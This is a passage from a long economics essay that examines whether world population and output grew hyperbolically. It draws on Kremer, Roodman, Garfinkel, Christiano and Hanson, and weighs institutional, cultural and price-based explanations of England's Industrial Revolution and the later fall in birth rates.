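| 1000 | 265 | about 1720 |
| 1500 | 425 | about 1950 |
| 1750 | 720 | about 2015 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | about 2017 |
| 1990 | 5,333 | about 2026 |

The date moves earlier when the population grows faster than the law implies, and later when it grows more slowly. From 10,000 BCE to the year 1, the population grew as if each billion people added 2.4 percentage points to the growth rate. That fell to 0.26 points from then until 1750, and rose to 0.50 from 1750 to 1990. The law thus describes the period from 1750 to 1990 very well, but the earlier record badly. It has also failed since 1990. It implies that a population of 8 billion should now be growing by 4.2% a year,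 but the actual rate is 0.9%.

Kremer's regression does not detect this mismatch because it starts each interval from the actual population, so errors don't build up. For the years 400 to 600, the line predicts growth of about 0.1% a year, but the table shows only 0.026%. An error of 0.07 percentage points barely affects the R² when other growth rates are near 2%, but over a thousand years it doubles the predicted population.

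The record can depart somewhat from steady acceleration without ruling out the feedback loop. Wars and epidemics can push a population off its trend for centuries, and Kremer suggests that early farming populations grew faster than his model implies partly because they were settling new land. One of his statistical tests shows a possible break at 200 BCE. But the sources for the population figures change at the same date, from archaeology and anthropology to written records such as Roman and Chinese censuses, so the break could reflect the change in sources rather than a change in how population grew.

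*Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years* (Nielsen, 2015) fits the record with three separate hyperbolic episodes. Three curves will always fit better than one, but a theory of a single continuous loop then has to explain why the curve changed.

### How reliable are the early figures?

Most long-run studies depend on the same source, McEvedy and Jones's 1978 atlas. Kremer used it for his figures for 10,000 BCE to 1900, and De Long built on Kremer's. Maddison made some of his own estimates but drew heavily on the atlas for the period before 1500, according to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023). Agreement among these series is therefore not independent confirmation.

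The same review found only two attempts to estimate world output over the long run, De Long's and Maddison's. De Long inferred early incomes from population growth, so any acceleration in his early output series partly repeats the acceleration in population.

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, the researcher Ben Garfinkel writes that, as far as he could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE ultimately come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He fitted the hyperbolic equation to the population data up to 1700 and got a range for B of roughly −0.2 to 0.5. That range excludes Kremer's value of 1 but includes 0, which means exponential growth. When he gave longer intervals more weight, B was above 0 for most of the period, mainly because of the interval from 10,000 to 5000 BCE.

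Whether population growth accelerated after the year 1 depends on a guess about the population at that date. With Kremer's figure of 170 million, average growth doubled from 0.037% a year over the preceding ten thousand years to 0.075% between the year 1 and 1700. Durand's range for the same date has a midpoint of 300 million. With that figure and the others unchanged, growth averaged 0.043% before the year 1 and 0.042% afterwards, so there is no acceleration.

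The evidence for acceleration is stronger over longer periods. Kremer puts growth between 200,000 and 10,000 BCE at less than 0.00073% a year, about a fiftieth of the rate over the next ten thousand years. The details of the earlier period are even more uncertain, but average growth before farming must have been far lower, because the later rate of about 0.04% a year, sustained for 190,000 years, would multiply a population by more than a billion trillion trillion. The low average could still conceal periods of rapid growth followed by collapse.

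### Roodman's model with random shocks

In Kremer's statistical method, a shock affects growth in only one interval. In a feedback loop, the effects last longer. An epidemic that kills a tenth of the population also leaves fewer inventors, which slows growth for generations.

In Roodman's model, the change in output at each instant is the sum of the hyperbolic term s·y^(1+B), a constant percentage gain or loss, and a random shock. Given a starting level of output, the model gives a probability distribution for output at any later date. Roodman chooses the values of s, B and the other parameters that make the recorded series as likely as possible.

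For world output since 10,000 BCE, he estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Doubling output would then raise its growth rate by about 46%, compared with 100% in Kremer's simple model. Starting from 2019 output, the median date at which output reaches infinity in the model is 2047, and the probability that it never does is about 1 in 10^69. This probability is conditional on the equation being right, so it is not the chance that actual growth will fail to explode.

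The 2047 date also requires growth to speed up quickly. In a simplified calculation that leaves out shocks and the constant percentage term and sets B at 0.55, output that reaches infinity in 2047 would be growing by 6.5% a year in 2019 and 8.7% in 2026. Actual output doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing by about 3.7% a year on average. If growth starts from that rate in 2019, the same calculation has output reaching infinity in the late 2060s. Roodman finished his paper in 2020 and posted it as a preprint in 2026, but his forecast still starts from 2019.

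Most of the historical figures fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions, which Roodman presents as a good fit. But if the model described the random shocks correctly, only about a fifth of the figures should fall in that range. The recorded series is smoother than the model implies, possibly because scholars drew a smooth line through dates for which they lacked evidence.

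Roodman's model fits output around the Industrial Revolution less well. When fitted only to figures up to 1700, it gives about a 10% chance of output as high as in 1820. Such an outcome is not very surprising, but he takes it as a sign that growth may speed up in distinct episodes that random shocks to a smooth process do not fully explain.

Since infinite output would violate the laws of physics, Roodman takes the result as a sign that output may rise much further, most plausibly because of AI, or may collapse. In a comment on Garfinkel's essay, he adds that even a small chance that the hyperbolic model is right makes extreme outcomes much more likely than a conventional forecast implies. Using the model this way is more defensible than relying on its median date, but how much it should raise the odds of extreme outcomes depends on how much weight the model deserves, and we can't determine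 that from its fit alone.

### A curve or a few jumps?

In 2000, the economist Robin Hanson proposed a different description, fitting world output over two million years as a sum of several parts, each growing exponentially at its own rate. Suppose one part of an economy starts at size 1,000 and grows by 0.1% a year, while another starts at size 1 and grows by 3%. Total growth stays below 0.2% for the first century. It reaches about 1.5% after about 240 years, when the two parts are equal in size, and almost 3% after 400 years. It then stays there because the fast part makes up nearly the whole economy.

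Hanson models economic output as a sum of exponentials, with hunting, farming and industry each overtaking the one before. The growth rate was roughly constant within each era and jumped between them. Roodman objects that, taken literally, this means the industrial part of the economy already existed two million years ago and was just too small to notice. Hanson's model also describes how output changed over time without explaining how one state of the economy produces the next. Kremer's equations do explain this.

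Garfinkel likewise thinks a one-time transition around the Industrial Revolution fits the record at least as well as a continuous trend. The two are hard to distinguish with a regression over the full record. If population had been constant until 1700 and then grown by 2% a year, the estimate of B would still be positive, because growth would have been faster when the population was larger.

Roodman replies that Kremer also tested whether the errors around his line looked random, a test that a badly wrong curve should fail. That is fair, but the results are not entirely reassuring. The Durbin–Watson statistic is 1.10 in Kremer's main regression, whereas it would be close to 2 if the error in one interval did not predict the error in the next. Kremer says the possible break in 200 BCE may explain the low value.

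Archaeology offers evidence independent of the 1978 atlas. Researchers count a region's radiocarbon-dated objects, such as charcoal and bones, from each period and treat a higher count as a sign of a larger population. They have to correct for the greater loss of older remains. In his reply to Garfinkel, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano raises another problem with the method, which is that people who change how they live may also leave behind different amounts of datable material.

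Garfinkel found that many of these regional series show short spurts of rapid growth, which archaeologists often link to the start of intensive farming. Archaeology magazine describes a study of 8,000 dates from across Europe by Stephen Shennan and his colleagues. Population boomed about 7,500 years ago, when Europe's first farming culture began, and again about 6,000 years ago, possibly because people had begun keeping animals for milk. After the booms, population fell by as much as 30 to 60%. One of the researchers suggests farming had used up forests and other resources.

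These booms and busts look more like separate episodes than a smooth curve. But they come from one region, and a world total could be much smoother if different regions boomed at different times. They still weaken Kremer's assumption that population tracked technology closely, since Europeans presumably did not lose their farming knowledge each time their population fell.

Zahid, Robinson and Kelly (2015), in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, question whether farming sped up population growth at all. They found that early farming societies in Europe grew at the same rate as foraging societies in North America at the time. Foragers in Wyoming and Colorado grew by about 0.041% a year between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, almost exactly the world average from 10,000 BCE to 1700 in the standard series. If that rate was typical, growth may have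 been roughly constant until a few centuries ago, which favors a late jump over the feedback loop. However, two regions are too few to establish this, and the foragers' rate cannot have applied to all of prehistory.

### How much weight should the early data get?

Christiano accepts that the population figures for the years 1 to 1500 are too unreliable to reveal a trend. He argues that this matters less than it seems, because if acceleration depends on how much the economy has grown, the record should be measured in doublings rather than years. In Kremer's table, the population doubled five times from 1 million BCE to 10,000 BCE, almost seven times from then to 1500, and nearly four times from 1500 to 1990. The disputed centuries are therefore only part of the evidence. Christiano also points out that growth accelerated over several centuries after 1500, a pattern that a sum of three exponentials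 fits badly.

Garfinkel replies that data from after 1500 cannot settle the question. A transition from farming to industry would also have taken time to spread from country to country, so a gradual rise in the world total fits both accounts. Potatoes and corn from the Americas also gave Old World populations a one-time boost after 1500. His argument is stronger. If Kremer's theory differs from its rivals mainly in predicting that growth rose before the Industrial Revolution, the evidence has to come from before then.

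Christiano and Garfinkel also disagree about which account is more plausible before looking at the data. Christiano favors continuous acceleration because it needs fewer assumptions than a model with three separate growth rates and two transition dates. Garfinkel finds it hard to believe that one simple equation could describe foraging, farming and industrial economies. He lists many differences between the last two, including their energy sources, education and political institutions. Christiano answers that a long list makes a sudden jump less likely, unless all the items changed together. Garfinkel thinks most of them did change within the same few centuries, though he admits that the usual explanations for this are never quite satisfying.

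China offers a partial test because its population records are unusually good. In Kremer's figures, it had 53 million people in the year 1, 50 million in 600, 115 million in 1200, 86 million in 1300 and 435 million in 1850. Christiano expects Roodman's model to fit these records better than a series of jumps, even though Roodman's model has fewer adjustable parameters. But Kremer's fitted line for China has an R² of only 0.30, so the fluctuations are large enough to hide almost any trend.

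Roodman's main objection is that Garfinkel focused on rejecting a B of 1, although any B above 0 means acceleration and Roodman's own estimate is 0.55. Garfinkel accepts the point. His range for the years before 1700 includes 0 and goes up to 0.5, which is within one standard error of Roodman's estimate. The early population data are therefore inconsistent with the simplest version of Kremer's model, in which B is 1, but they don't show whether growth was hyperbolic at a slower rate or didn't accelerate.

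This leaves less disagreement about the future than one might expect. Hanson extrapolated from the eras he identified to a new one in which output doubles within days or weeks, although two transitions are a very small sample. Garfinkel thinks that if growth has jumped twice, there is a more than 50% chance it will jump again. Christiano summarizes the lesson of history as "maybe, maybe not", and concedes that decades of slowing growth make stagnation more likely than the long-run pattern alone would imply.

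### Does the model predict acceleration with modern numbers?

Garfinkel also reports that Kremer's model may not predict hyperbolic growth if one of its parameters comes from recent data. With λ at 1, the model's B equals 1 − (1 − φ)(1 − α). If 1 − φ is 3 and land's share, 1 − α, is one-third, B is 0. Any higher value of 1 − φ makes B negative, and growth slows down.

The modern estimate is very close to 3, so its units matter. In the 2020 version of their paper, Bloom and colleagues put 1 − φ at 3.1 for the United States, dividing research spending by pay to get a number of researchers. Research in Roodman's model uses output instead of people, so he divided by consumer prices instead and got 4.0. Pay rose faster than prices, so research effort grew more in Roodman's units, and the productivity of each unit appears to have fallen further.

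| Land's share | B if 1 − φ is 3.1 (researchers) | B if 1 − φ is 4.0 (spending) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| One-third | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| One-half | −0.55 | −1.00 |

Kremer's equation uses the number of people, so 3.1 is the right figure for it. In a Malthusian economy the two measures would rise together, because income per person hardly changes. The choice between them matters here only because the estimates come from a period when pay was rising.

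Roodman replies that land is only a small part of what an economy uses to produce output. In his example, machines and skills also grow with output, which leaves fixed resources with a share of 10%. With that share, even his own estimate of −3 for φ is not nearly low enough to stop the acceleration. This is a good reply for an economy with plenty of machines and educated workers, but a weaker one for early farmers, who had few of either and depended heavily on land.

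If land's share is one-third, a B of 0.55 would require 1 − φ to be about 1.35, less than half the modern estimate. If the modern estimate applied throughout history, population growth would have been nearly constant, and something outside the loop would have to explain its rise after 1700. Kremer allows for such a cause. When he ends his data in 1960, he finds a possible break around 1800, and he suggests that social and economic changes may have made each person more inventive, or that one group of inventions may have made others easier.

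## Institutions and culture as explanations of the Industrial Revolution

Kremer's possible break around 1800 coincides with the Industrial Revolution, but population size cannot explain why it began in Britain. Even in 1300, China had about twelve times as many people as England would have in 1780. India was also far more populous than Britain. If each country had relied on its own inventors and customers, China should have industrialized first, but England did so nearly two centuries earlier. In *Spatial Competition, Innovation and Institutions*, Desmet, Greif and Parente (2018) see this as a problem for any theory that relies only on market size.

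Defenders of the population–ideas loop can reply that a country is the wrong unit of analysis. Britain used paper and gunpowder, which the Chinese had invented, so British inventors were building on the work of a much larger population than their own. With this reply, the theory can still explain when the world industrialized, but not where. If every country could use every idea, something else must explain the difference between Britain and China. If ideas spread slowly, China's larger population should have given it the advantage. Europeans may have learned from one another faster than people elsewhere did, but probably because of printing, trade or the freedom to publish, which are already part of the rival explanations.

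### Secure property and the date of 1688

In 1989, Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued that England's political settlement after the Glorious Revolution of 1688 laid the foundation for growth. Parliament had replaced one king with another, and from then on it shared power with the Crown and the common-law courts, which made property more secure. Someone who expects the king to seize a profitable mill has little reason to build one, and even less to spend years inventing a better design.

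The argument implies that growth should have started, or at least sped up, after 1688. Bouscasse and colleagues tested this by estimating English productivity from 1250 to 1870. They start from the production formula in Kremer's model and assume that employers pay workers what one more worker adds to output. With land fixed, the wage is then

W = αA / P^(1−α)

Anyone who knows the wage, the population and the exponent 1 − α can therefore work out A. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate the exponent by comparing wages and population before and after the Black Death, which killed people for reasons unrelated to technology. Their estimate is 0.70, much higher than the land share of one-third that Kremer used, and it means that halving the population raises wages by about 62%. However, the exponent overstates land's share if land and labor are poor substitutes, and under one plausible assumption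 about how easily they substitute, the share is 0.46.

In 1630, England had almost exactly the same population and wages as in 1300. In between, plagues halved the population and raised wages, then the population recovered and wages fell. If technology had improved over those three centuries, the same number of people should have earned more in 1630. During the seventeenth century, wages and population began to rise together, which constant technology cannot explain.

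Bouscasse and colleagues estimate productivity growth with three versions of their model. The table shows the average growth per decade.

| Version of the model | Before 1600 | 1600 to about 1800 | After 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labor only | 0% | 4% | 19% |
| With capital added | 0% | 3% | 16% |
| With capital, and with land becoming less important after 1760 | 0% | 2% | 5% |

They prefer the last version, in which land became less important to production. Before steam power, people got most of their energy from land, by growing wood for fuel and feed for animals. Coal removed much of this limit, and the estimated exponent on land fell from 0.54 in 1760 to 0.29 in 1860. Because land is fixed in supply, output could grow faster once it depended less on land, even with only a modest rise in productivity growth. But the steam engine was itself an invention, so this version counts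 some of the gain from new ideas as a change in land's role, and it doesn't show that ideas were unimportant.

All three versions put the most likely start of growth around 1600. The first gives a 73% probability that growth began before 1680, and its estimate of productivity in 1680 is 34% higher than in 1600. Its estimates also show no jump in productivity growth after the Glorious Revolution of 1688. Productivity grew by 3.2% a decade from 1600 to 1640, 4.2% from 1640 to 1680 and 4.5% from 1680 to 1810. The settlement of 1688 therefore probably did not start English growth, but it may have helped to sustain it, for example through the many acts Parliament later passed that reorganized rights to land.

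The date of 1600 is less certain than these figures suggest. An earlier series by the economic historian Gregory Clark puts English productivity no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, whereas Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that it rose by 95% between 1500 and 1850. Their result fits better with Robert Allen's estimate that farming productivity rose by 162% over the same period. Stephen Broadberry and his colleagues estimate that output per person grew slowly from as early as 1270. Productivity in these calculations is the part of output that land, labor and capital don't explain, so it can rise when a landowner reorganizes scattered fields into a better farm, even if nobody has a new idea.

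### Trade and landowning farmers

Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson argue that growth came before political change. In their account, Atlantic trade after 1500 enriched English merchants, who then demanded secure property rights and won them through the Civil War of the 1640s and the Glorious Revolution. Bouscasse and colleagues note that growth starting around 1600 fits this order of events well. The argument explains the aftermath less well, because the new rights should have raised growth, but there was no large increase in English productivity soon after either event.

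This account gives scale theorists a second reply, that good institutions were partly a result of scale if larger markets created the merchants who demanded them. But trade does not make property secure everywhere. A king who controls overseas trade can use the profits to strengthen his own power, so market size cannot fully explain which institutions follow.

Allen described a slower institutional change. From the twelfth century, free farmers gained full ownership of their land with help from royal courts. Serfdom collapsed when labor became scarce after the Black Death, and the Crown later protected tenants from eviction. By the sixteenth century, many yeomen (farmers with a substantial stake in their land) could expect to keep the gains from improving it. This fits the estimated start of growth better than 1688 does. But a change that took six centuries is hard to test with a single date,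 and several other things happened in England around 1600. London grew from 55,000 people in 1520 to 475,000 in 1670, skilled refugees arrived from the continent, and woolen exports expanded rapidly. London's growth also fits Kuznets's view that creative people do better work in large cities.

### Did growth start suddenly?

Growth that starts in 1600 seems to contradict the smooth acceleration that Kremer's theory predicts. In his figures, world population rose from about 360 million in 1300 to 545 million in 1600, so his simple model implies that technology was already growing in 1300, at about two-thirds of its 1600 rate.

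The English estimates contradict Kremer's model less than they appear to. Kremer's fitted line predicts population growth from population, and multiplying the result by the land exponent of 0.54 converts it into productivity growth. This gives about 1% a decade between 1250 and 1600 and about 2% between 1600 and 1800. The preferred estimates for England are 0% (with a range of −1% to 1%) for the earlier period and 2% (1% to 4%) for the later one. A gradual acceleration is therefore only just consistent with the earlier data but fits the later data well. In a similar check, Bouscasse and colleagues find that the world's actual population growth from 1200 to 1500 implies productivity growth of only 0.4% a decade, which their estimates cannot distinguish from zero.

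The same conversion gives about 3% a decade for the years after 1810, compared with an estimate of 5%, so the smooth curve fits less well once industry starts growing rapidly. The method also can't show how suddenly growth changed, because it allows the average rate to change only in 1810 and at one earlier date. Even a gradual rise would appear as two steps. Growth could also have started suddenly in one country while accelerating smoothly in the world as a whole.

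### Culture, wages and skills

Other historians think beliefs changed before institutions did. The economic historian Joel Mokyr argues that educated Europeans came to believe that science and reason could improve human life, and they looked for knowledge with practical uses. Deirdre McCloskey puts more weight on a new respect for merchants and inventors. In both accounts, a society with millions of able people can still produce few inventions if ambitious people prefer to become priests, officials or soldiers.

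The spread of printing after 1450 gives these accounts some support. Books became much cheaper, literacy rose in England during the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, and Jeremiah Dittmar found that European cities exposed to printing grew substantially faster than otherwise similar cities. This is good evidence that cheaper communication helped cities grow, but only indirect evidence about beliefs. Bouscasse and colleagues also point out that it is hard to say exactly when a cultural theory implies growth should begin. Mokyr's and McCloskey's accounts are consistent with a start around 1600, or several decades earlier or later.

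In later work, Allen attributed the Industrial Revolution to prices. British wages were high in the eighteenth century and coal was cheap, so machines that saved labor and burned coal were more profitable in Britain than elsewhere. Suppose a spinning machine costs £50 a year to run and replaces four workers. If each worker earns £15 a year, the machine saves £10 a year, but if each earns £10, it loses £10. An inventor in a country with the lower wage could know how to build the machine and still have no reason to do so.

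Allen's explanation reverses the usual effect of population on invention. In a Malthusian economy, a larger population lowers wages, which reduces the reward for inventing machines that replace workers. A populous country could therefore have many potential inventors but little demand for such machines. Allen's account does not explain how growth began, because it relies on seventeenth-century growth having already raised wages. But it may explain why Britain went on to invent machines like the spinning jenny and the steam engine.

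Clark's figures for unskilled builders show real wages rising sharply after 1800, but Allen's and Charles Feinstein's series show them stagnating for a few decades longer. These differences hardly affect the productivity estimates of Bouscasse and colleagues. They matter more for Allen's argument. But even perfect data on English wages could not settle it, because the incentive to invent a machine depends on wages relative to the costs of fuel and equipment, and on how that ratio compared with the ratio in other countries.

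High wages also give employers no special reason to replace workers with machines if those workers earn more because they produce more. Morgan Kelly, Mokyr and Cormac Ó Gráda emphasize the quality of Britain's workers, especially its skilled craftsmen. An inventor with a good design still needed millwrights and clockmakers who could cut accurate gears, keep the machine running and improve it. The number of people with the right skills would then matter more than the total population, much as US immigrants with more schooling had a larger effect on patents.

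Skilled workers could also hold back industrialization. *Spatial Competition, Innovation and Institutions* argues that craftsmen fiercely resisted many new technologies because they expected to earn less. A guild (an organization that controlled a craft in a town) could protect its members by keeping a machine out. But if a nearby town adopted the machine and sold cheaper cloth, the guild's members would lose their customers anyway, so resistance would gain them little. In this theory, industrialization depends on competition between the places that guilds controlled rather than on market size. Desmet and colleagues report that their model correctly predicts when England industrialized and when it pulled ahead of China. This makes guild resistance a serious candidate for explaining the gap between the two countries, though a model with different institutions might match the same two dates.

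### People and rewards in one model

In *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (1999), Jones brings both sides together. His model keeps the population–ideas loop and adds π, the share of output that goes to people who look for new ideas. Workers move between producing goods and looking for ideas until both pay equally well, so π is also the share of the workforce that looks for ideas. If L is the size of the workforce, the number of new ideas is

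new ideas = δ · (πL)^λ · A^φ

The constant δ measures research productivity. Jones sets λ at 3/4, φ at 1/2 and land's share at one-third. He then simulates the world economy in 25-year steps from 25,000 BCE. Births and deaths depend on income, and couples have fewer children once they become rich enough.

He first keeps π at 0.5% throughout. Income barely changes for thousands of years, then rises sharply around the time of the Industrial Revolution, although the simulated population is too large for most of history. In this model, people and accumulated knowledge are enough to produce an industrial revolution without any improvement in institutions.

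Jones lets π vary to match the population record exactly. The table shows how much each part of the formula contributed to the flow of ideas, with the first period set to 1. The last column is the product of the other three, apart from rounding.

| Period | Population | Earlier knowledge | Rewards to inventors | New ideas per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 to 10,000 BCE | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10,000 to 5000 BCE | 1.1 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 4 |
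| 5000 BCE to 1 CE | 1.4 | 1.1 | 26.9 | 39 |
| 1 to 1000 | 19.1 | 2.0 | 6.9 | 267 |
| 1000 to 1500 | 26.7 | 2.3 | 16.9 | 1,027 |
| 1500 to 1900 | 38.2 | 2.6 | 38.8 | 3,834 |
| 1900 to 2000 | 107.8 | 4.2 | 244.7 | 110,467 |

Better rewards multiply the yearly flow of ideas by 245, a larger population by 108 and earlier discoveries by 4, for a total increase of about 110,000-fold. Jones concludes that rewards were the most important factor in the transition to modern growth. On a logarithmic scale, which makes multiplied factors easier to compare, rewards account for about 47% of the increase, population for 40% and earlier discoveries for 12%. Rewards and population contribute almost equally up to 1900, and the larger role of rewards comes entirely from the twentieth century.

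However, Jones inferred the factor of 245 rather than observing it. For each period, he chose the value of π that made the simulated population match the record. If population grew quickly because of better medicine, more schooling or the spread of potatoes, that growth appears in the calculation as a higher reward for inventors. Where population grew more slowly than the model predicted even with no new ideas, he set π to zero and added a temporary loss of output to represent war, disease or famine.

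Some of the fitted values are hard to believe as a history of rewards. The simulated world has no new ideas between 1100 and 1500, although printing with movable type began to spread in Europe around 1450. It also has none in the seventeenth century, when English productivity probably started to grow. Rewards are higher between 4000 and 3000 BCE, at 0.46% of output, than in the nineteenth century, at 0.40%. Jones sees the early peak as a possible sign that the first civilizations encouraged invention, but it could just as well reflect the spread of farming or errors in early population figures.

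If φ were 1, the model would require inventors to receive about 5% of output around 5000 BCE, which Jones considers implausible. He chose 1/2 partly because it gave a more believable history of rewards. This is a reasonable way to choose a value, but it means the history of rewards cannot serve as independent support for the model.

In his main counterfactual, Jones keeps π at its nineteenth-century value of 0.40% instead of letting it rise to 5% in the twentieth. An industrial revolution still happens, but more than 300 years later. Jones therefore concludes that some industrial revolution was inevitable, but not the one that occurred. His conclusion that some industrial revolution was inevitable depends on the condition from Kremer's general model, λ > (1 − φ)(1 − α). With Jones's values, the left side is 0.75 and the right side is about 0.17, so the condition holds easily. If 1 − φ is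 instead 3.1, the modern US estimate, the condition fails, and steady population growth could not free the economy from the Malthusian trap.

Jones's model treats the world as one region, so it can address when the world industrialized but not why Britain was first. He suggests that the rise and fall of institutions might explain why ancient Rome and China had periods of growth that did not last, and notes that testing this would require a model with separate regions and ideas that spread between them.

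### Market size and small differences in cost

A larger market can also encourage invention by making firms larger. *The Evolution of Markets and the Revolution of Industry* (Desmet and Parente, 2009) models an economy in which more customers support more varieties of goods. Buyers can then switch more easily between similar goods, so firms have to cut their profit margins and sell more to cover their fixed costs. Suppose a better loom costs £100 to introduce and saves £1 on each roll of cloth. A workshop that makes 50 rolls would lose £50, but a factory that makes 500 would gain £400. In the model, industry takes off once competition has made firms large enough for such investments to pay.

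Desmet and Parente fit their model to England before 1700 and after 1950, and the model reproduces growth in population and income between those dates fairly well. Some historical evidence supports the mechanism. New consumer goods spread before the Industrial Revolution, and about half of the 166 textile improvements recorded between 1715 and 1800 concerned new products rather than cheaper ways of making old ones. But they found no good figures for the size of English firms before industrialization, the period that matters most for their theory.

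Desmet and Parente also use the model to test how sensitive the date of the take-off is. Raising firms' fixed operating costs by 25% delays it by 175 years, and raising the cost of innovation by 25% delays it by 550 years. They interpret both changes as slightly worse institutions. Starting with 10% lower farming productivity delays the take-off by 250 years. When growth before industrialization is this slow, a small disadvantage takes centuries to overcome. A modest difference in regulation or security could therefore have outweighed a large difference in population, which may help explain China's delay. But they caution that their experiments concern only England, because latecomers could borrow technology from countries that had already industrialized.

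This model represents institutions as costs that the researchers set, so it does not show that larger markets produce better institutions. In an earlier version, Parente and Desmet (2008) attribute England's head start to lighter regulation as well as to a growing population and falling trade costs. They treat institutions and scale as joint causes, without explaining either by the other.

### How to tell the explanations apart

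Productivity estimates for several regions of China, India and continental Europe, made with the same method as those for England, would help explain why growth began. If it began at about the same time in most of these regions, a worldwide cause such as a larger pool of ideas would become more likely. If it began only in England, the cause was probably local. Comparing towns of similar size with stronger and weaker guilds could show how much guild resistance mattered. Direct measures of what inventors earned from patents, prizes and patrons would test whether rewards followed the path that Jones had to assume.

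The explanations also differ on what would happen if the number of researchers rose sharply. In Jones's formula, ideas depend on π times L, so an additional researcher contributes the same amount whether the population has grown or better rewards have drawn someone out of another job. With his λ of 3/4, ten times as many researchers produce about 5.6 times as many ideas a year. Rewards work in his model by increasing the number of researchers, so his large factor for rewards is no reason to doubt that more researchers would speed up invention.

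The other accounts give more reason for doubt. If Allen is right, cheap and plentiful labor weakens the incentive to invent labor-saving machines, so more researchers would help less unless someone had a reason to buy their inventions. If Desmet and Parente are right, firms also need enough customers to cover the cost of introducing an invention. Where craftsmen, officials or established firms can block a new technology, the inventions of additional researchers would mostly go unused until a competitor somewhere else adopted them.

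## How falling birth rates broke the loop

### Technology outruns births

In the countries that industrialized, families eventually stopped having more children as their incomes rose. The fuller version of Kremer's model shows how the loop itself could have caused this. In that version, population growth is zero when income per person is m, rises with income up to some maximum, and falls at higher incomes.

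As invention speeds up, population can keep pace only if income rises gradually. Eventually, technology improves too quickly for population to keep pace even at its maximum growth rate. Income rises faster, and higher income then reduces population growth.

In the earlier worked example, if population could grow by at most 2% a year, it would keep up with technology until there were 4 billion people. The actual population growth rate peaked when there were a little over 3 billion.

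As long as λ is above (1 − φ)(1 − α), the condition for acceleration, income cannot settle at a level where population is still growing, because the growing population would produce ideas fast enough to raise income again. The model therefore explains why income reaches the turning point. Kremer assumes that the turning point exists, because studies found that births rose with income in poor societies and fell with income in richer ones. He mentions several possible reasons, including that parents with higher wages give up more income when they spend time on children.

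### Fewer, better-schooled children

In *Population, Technology, and Growth*, Galor and Weil (1997) derive the fall in births from faster technological change, building on an argument by the economist Theodore Schultz. Children can learn to farm by watching their parents if methods hardly change, but when methods change quickly, some of what the parents know is out of date, and schooling helps children judge the new methods. Parents then have a reason to pay for schooling, and since they can't afford it for as many children, they have fewer.

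In their model, raising children takes parents' time, and each child has a single parent. Suppose each adult spends a fifth of her time on children, and a child without schooling takes a tenth of it. Each adult then raises two children, and the population doubles every generation. If schooling doubles the time each child needs, each adult raises only one, and the population stops growing.

Higher income has no effect on this choice once people are comfortably above subsistence. When poorer parents earn more, they need less time to earn their food and can raise more children, but they don't give them more schooling. Parents choose schooling only when technological change exceeds a certain speed.

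Technology improves faster in the model when the population is larger or better educated. In a small population, technology changes too slowly to make schooling worthwhile. Once the population is large enough, parents begin to educate their children. Those children improve technology faster, which makes schooling more valuable. At first families also have more children, because rising income increases family size more than the cost of schooling reduces it. Later the cost of schooling has the larger effect, and population growth falls.

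England's history roughly follows this order. Average schooling in England and Wales rose from 2.3 years for people born in 1801–05 to 5.2 years for those born in 1852–56 and 9.1 for those born around 1900. Fertility peaked in 1871, and annual births per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44 then fell from 154 in the 1870s to 109 in the first decade of the twentieth century. But a common cause, such as laws that kept children out of factories, could have produced both trends. The model implies that families would get larger again if technological change slowed permanently. That fits poorly with recent decades, when US growth has been slower than in the 1950s and 1960s but fertility in rich countries has stayed low.

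Lottery wins provide more direct evidence that the link from income to births has gone. Geruso and Spears report that women in the United States and Sweden who win jackpots do not have substantially larger families than women who play and lose, but Crafts and Mills found that births in England before 1760 rose clearly with earnings. The lottery results fit Galor and Weil's claim that income no longer matters, but they do not test the explanation based on parents' time, because a jackpot does not raise anyone's wage.

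### From acceleration to a constant rate

A growing population can still speed up invention after the transition, but faster invention no longer makes the population grow faster. The effect is easiest to see in an equation for the growth rate of technology, Ȧ/A, which we can call x. From the general research equation, the percentage rate at which x itself changes is

ẋ/x = λn − (1 − φ)x

Here n is the growth rate of the number of researchers. More researchers push x up, and the increasing difficulty of finding ideas pulls it down. In a Malthusian economy in which a constant share of people do research, n equals x/(1 − α), so the equation becomes

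ẋ/x = x · [λ/(1 − α) − (1 − φ)]

The bracket is positive whenever Kremer's condition for acceleration holds. Faster technological growth then makes ideas get harder to find at a faster rate, but it also brings enough new researchers to outweigh this, so x keeps rising.

After the transition, n no longer depends on x. If x is high, the difficulty of finding ideas outweighs the growth in researchers and x falls. If x is low, it rises. It settles where the two balance, which gives the formula that Kremer used for modern growth:

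x = λn / (1 − φ)

Jones proposed this semi-endogenous theory in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995) because the growth record of industrial countries contradicted models in which a larger research effort permanently raises the growth rate.

*The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (Fernald and Jones, 2014) reports that between 1950 and 2007 the number of researchers grew by 4.2% a year and technology by 1.61%, which makes λ/(1 − φ) about 0.38. If the number of researchers now grew by only 1% a year, technology growth would eventually fall to 0.38% a year, but the slowdown would take a long time. With λ at 1, technology would be growing by 0.94% a year after 25 years, 0.71% after 50 and 0.53% after a century.

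### How US growth stayed near 2%

The formula ties technology to the number of researchers, and that number can grow faster than the population if a rising share of people do research. Fernald and Jones use this to explain why US growth held up while population growth slowed. Of the roughly 2% annual growth in output per hour between 1950 and 2007, they attribute 1.2 percentage points to the rising share of researchers in advanced countries, 0.4 to better-educated workers and 0.4 to a growing population.

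Only the last 0.4 points of growth can continue indefinitely, and only if the population keeps growing. The figures imply that the share of workers doing research rose about sixfold in 57 years, which cannot continue forever. Adults' average schooling had been rising by about a year per decade, but it had stopped rising for the most recent generations in the data. Jones (2002) showed in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* that such temporary sources can keep growth constant as long as the research share and schooling rise steadily.

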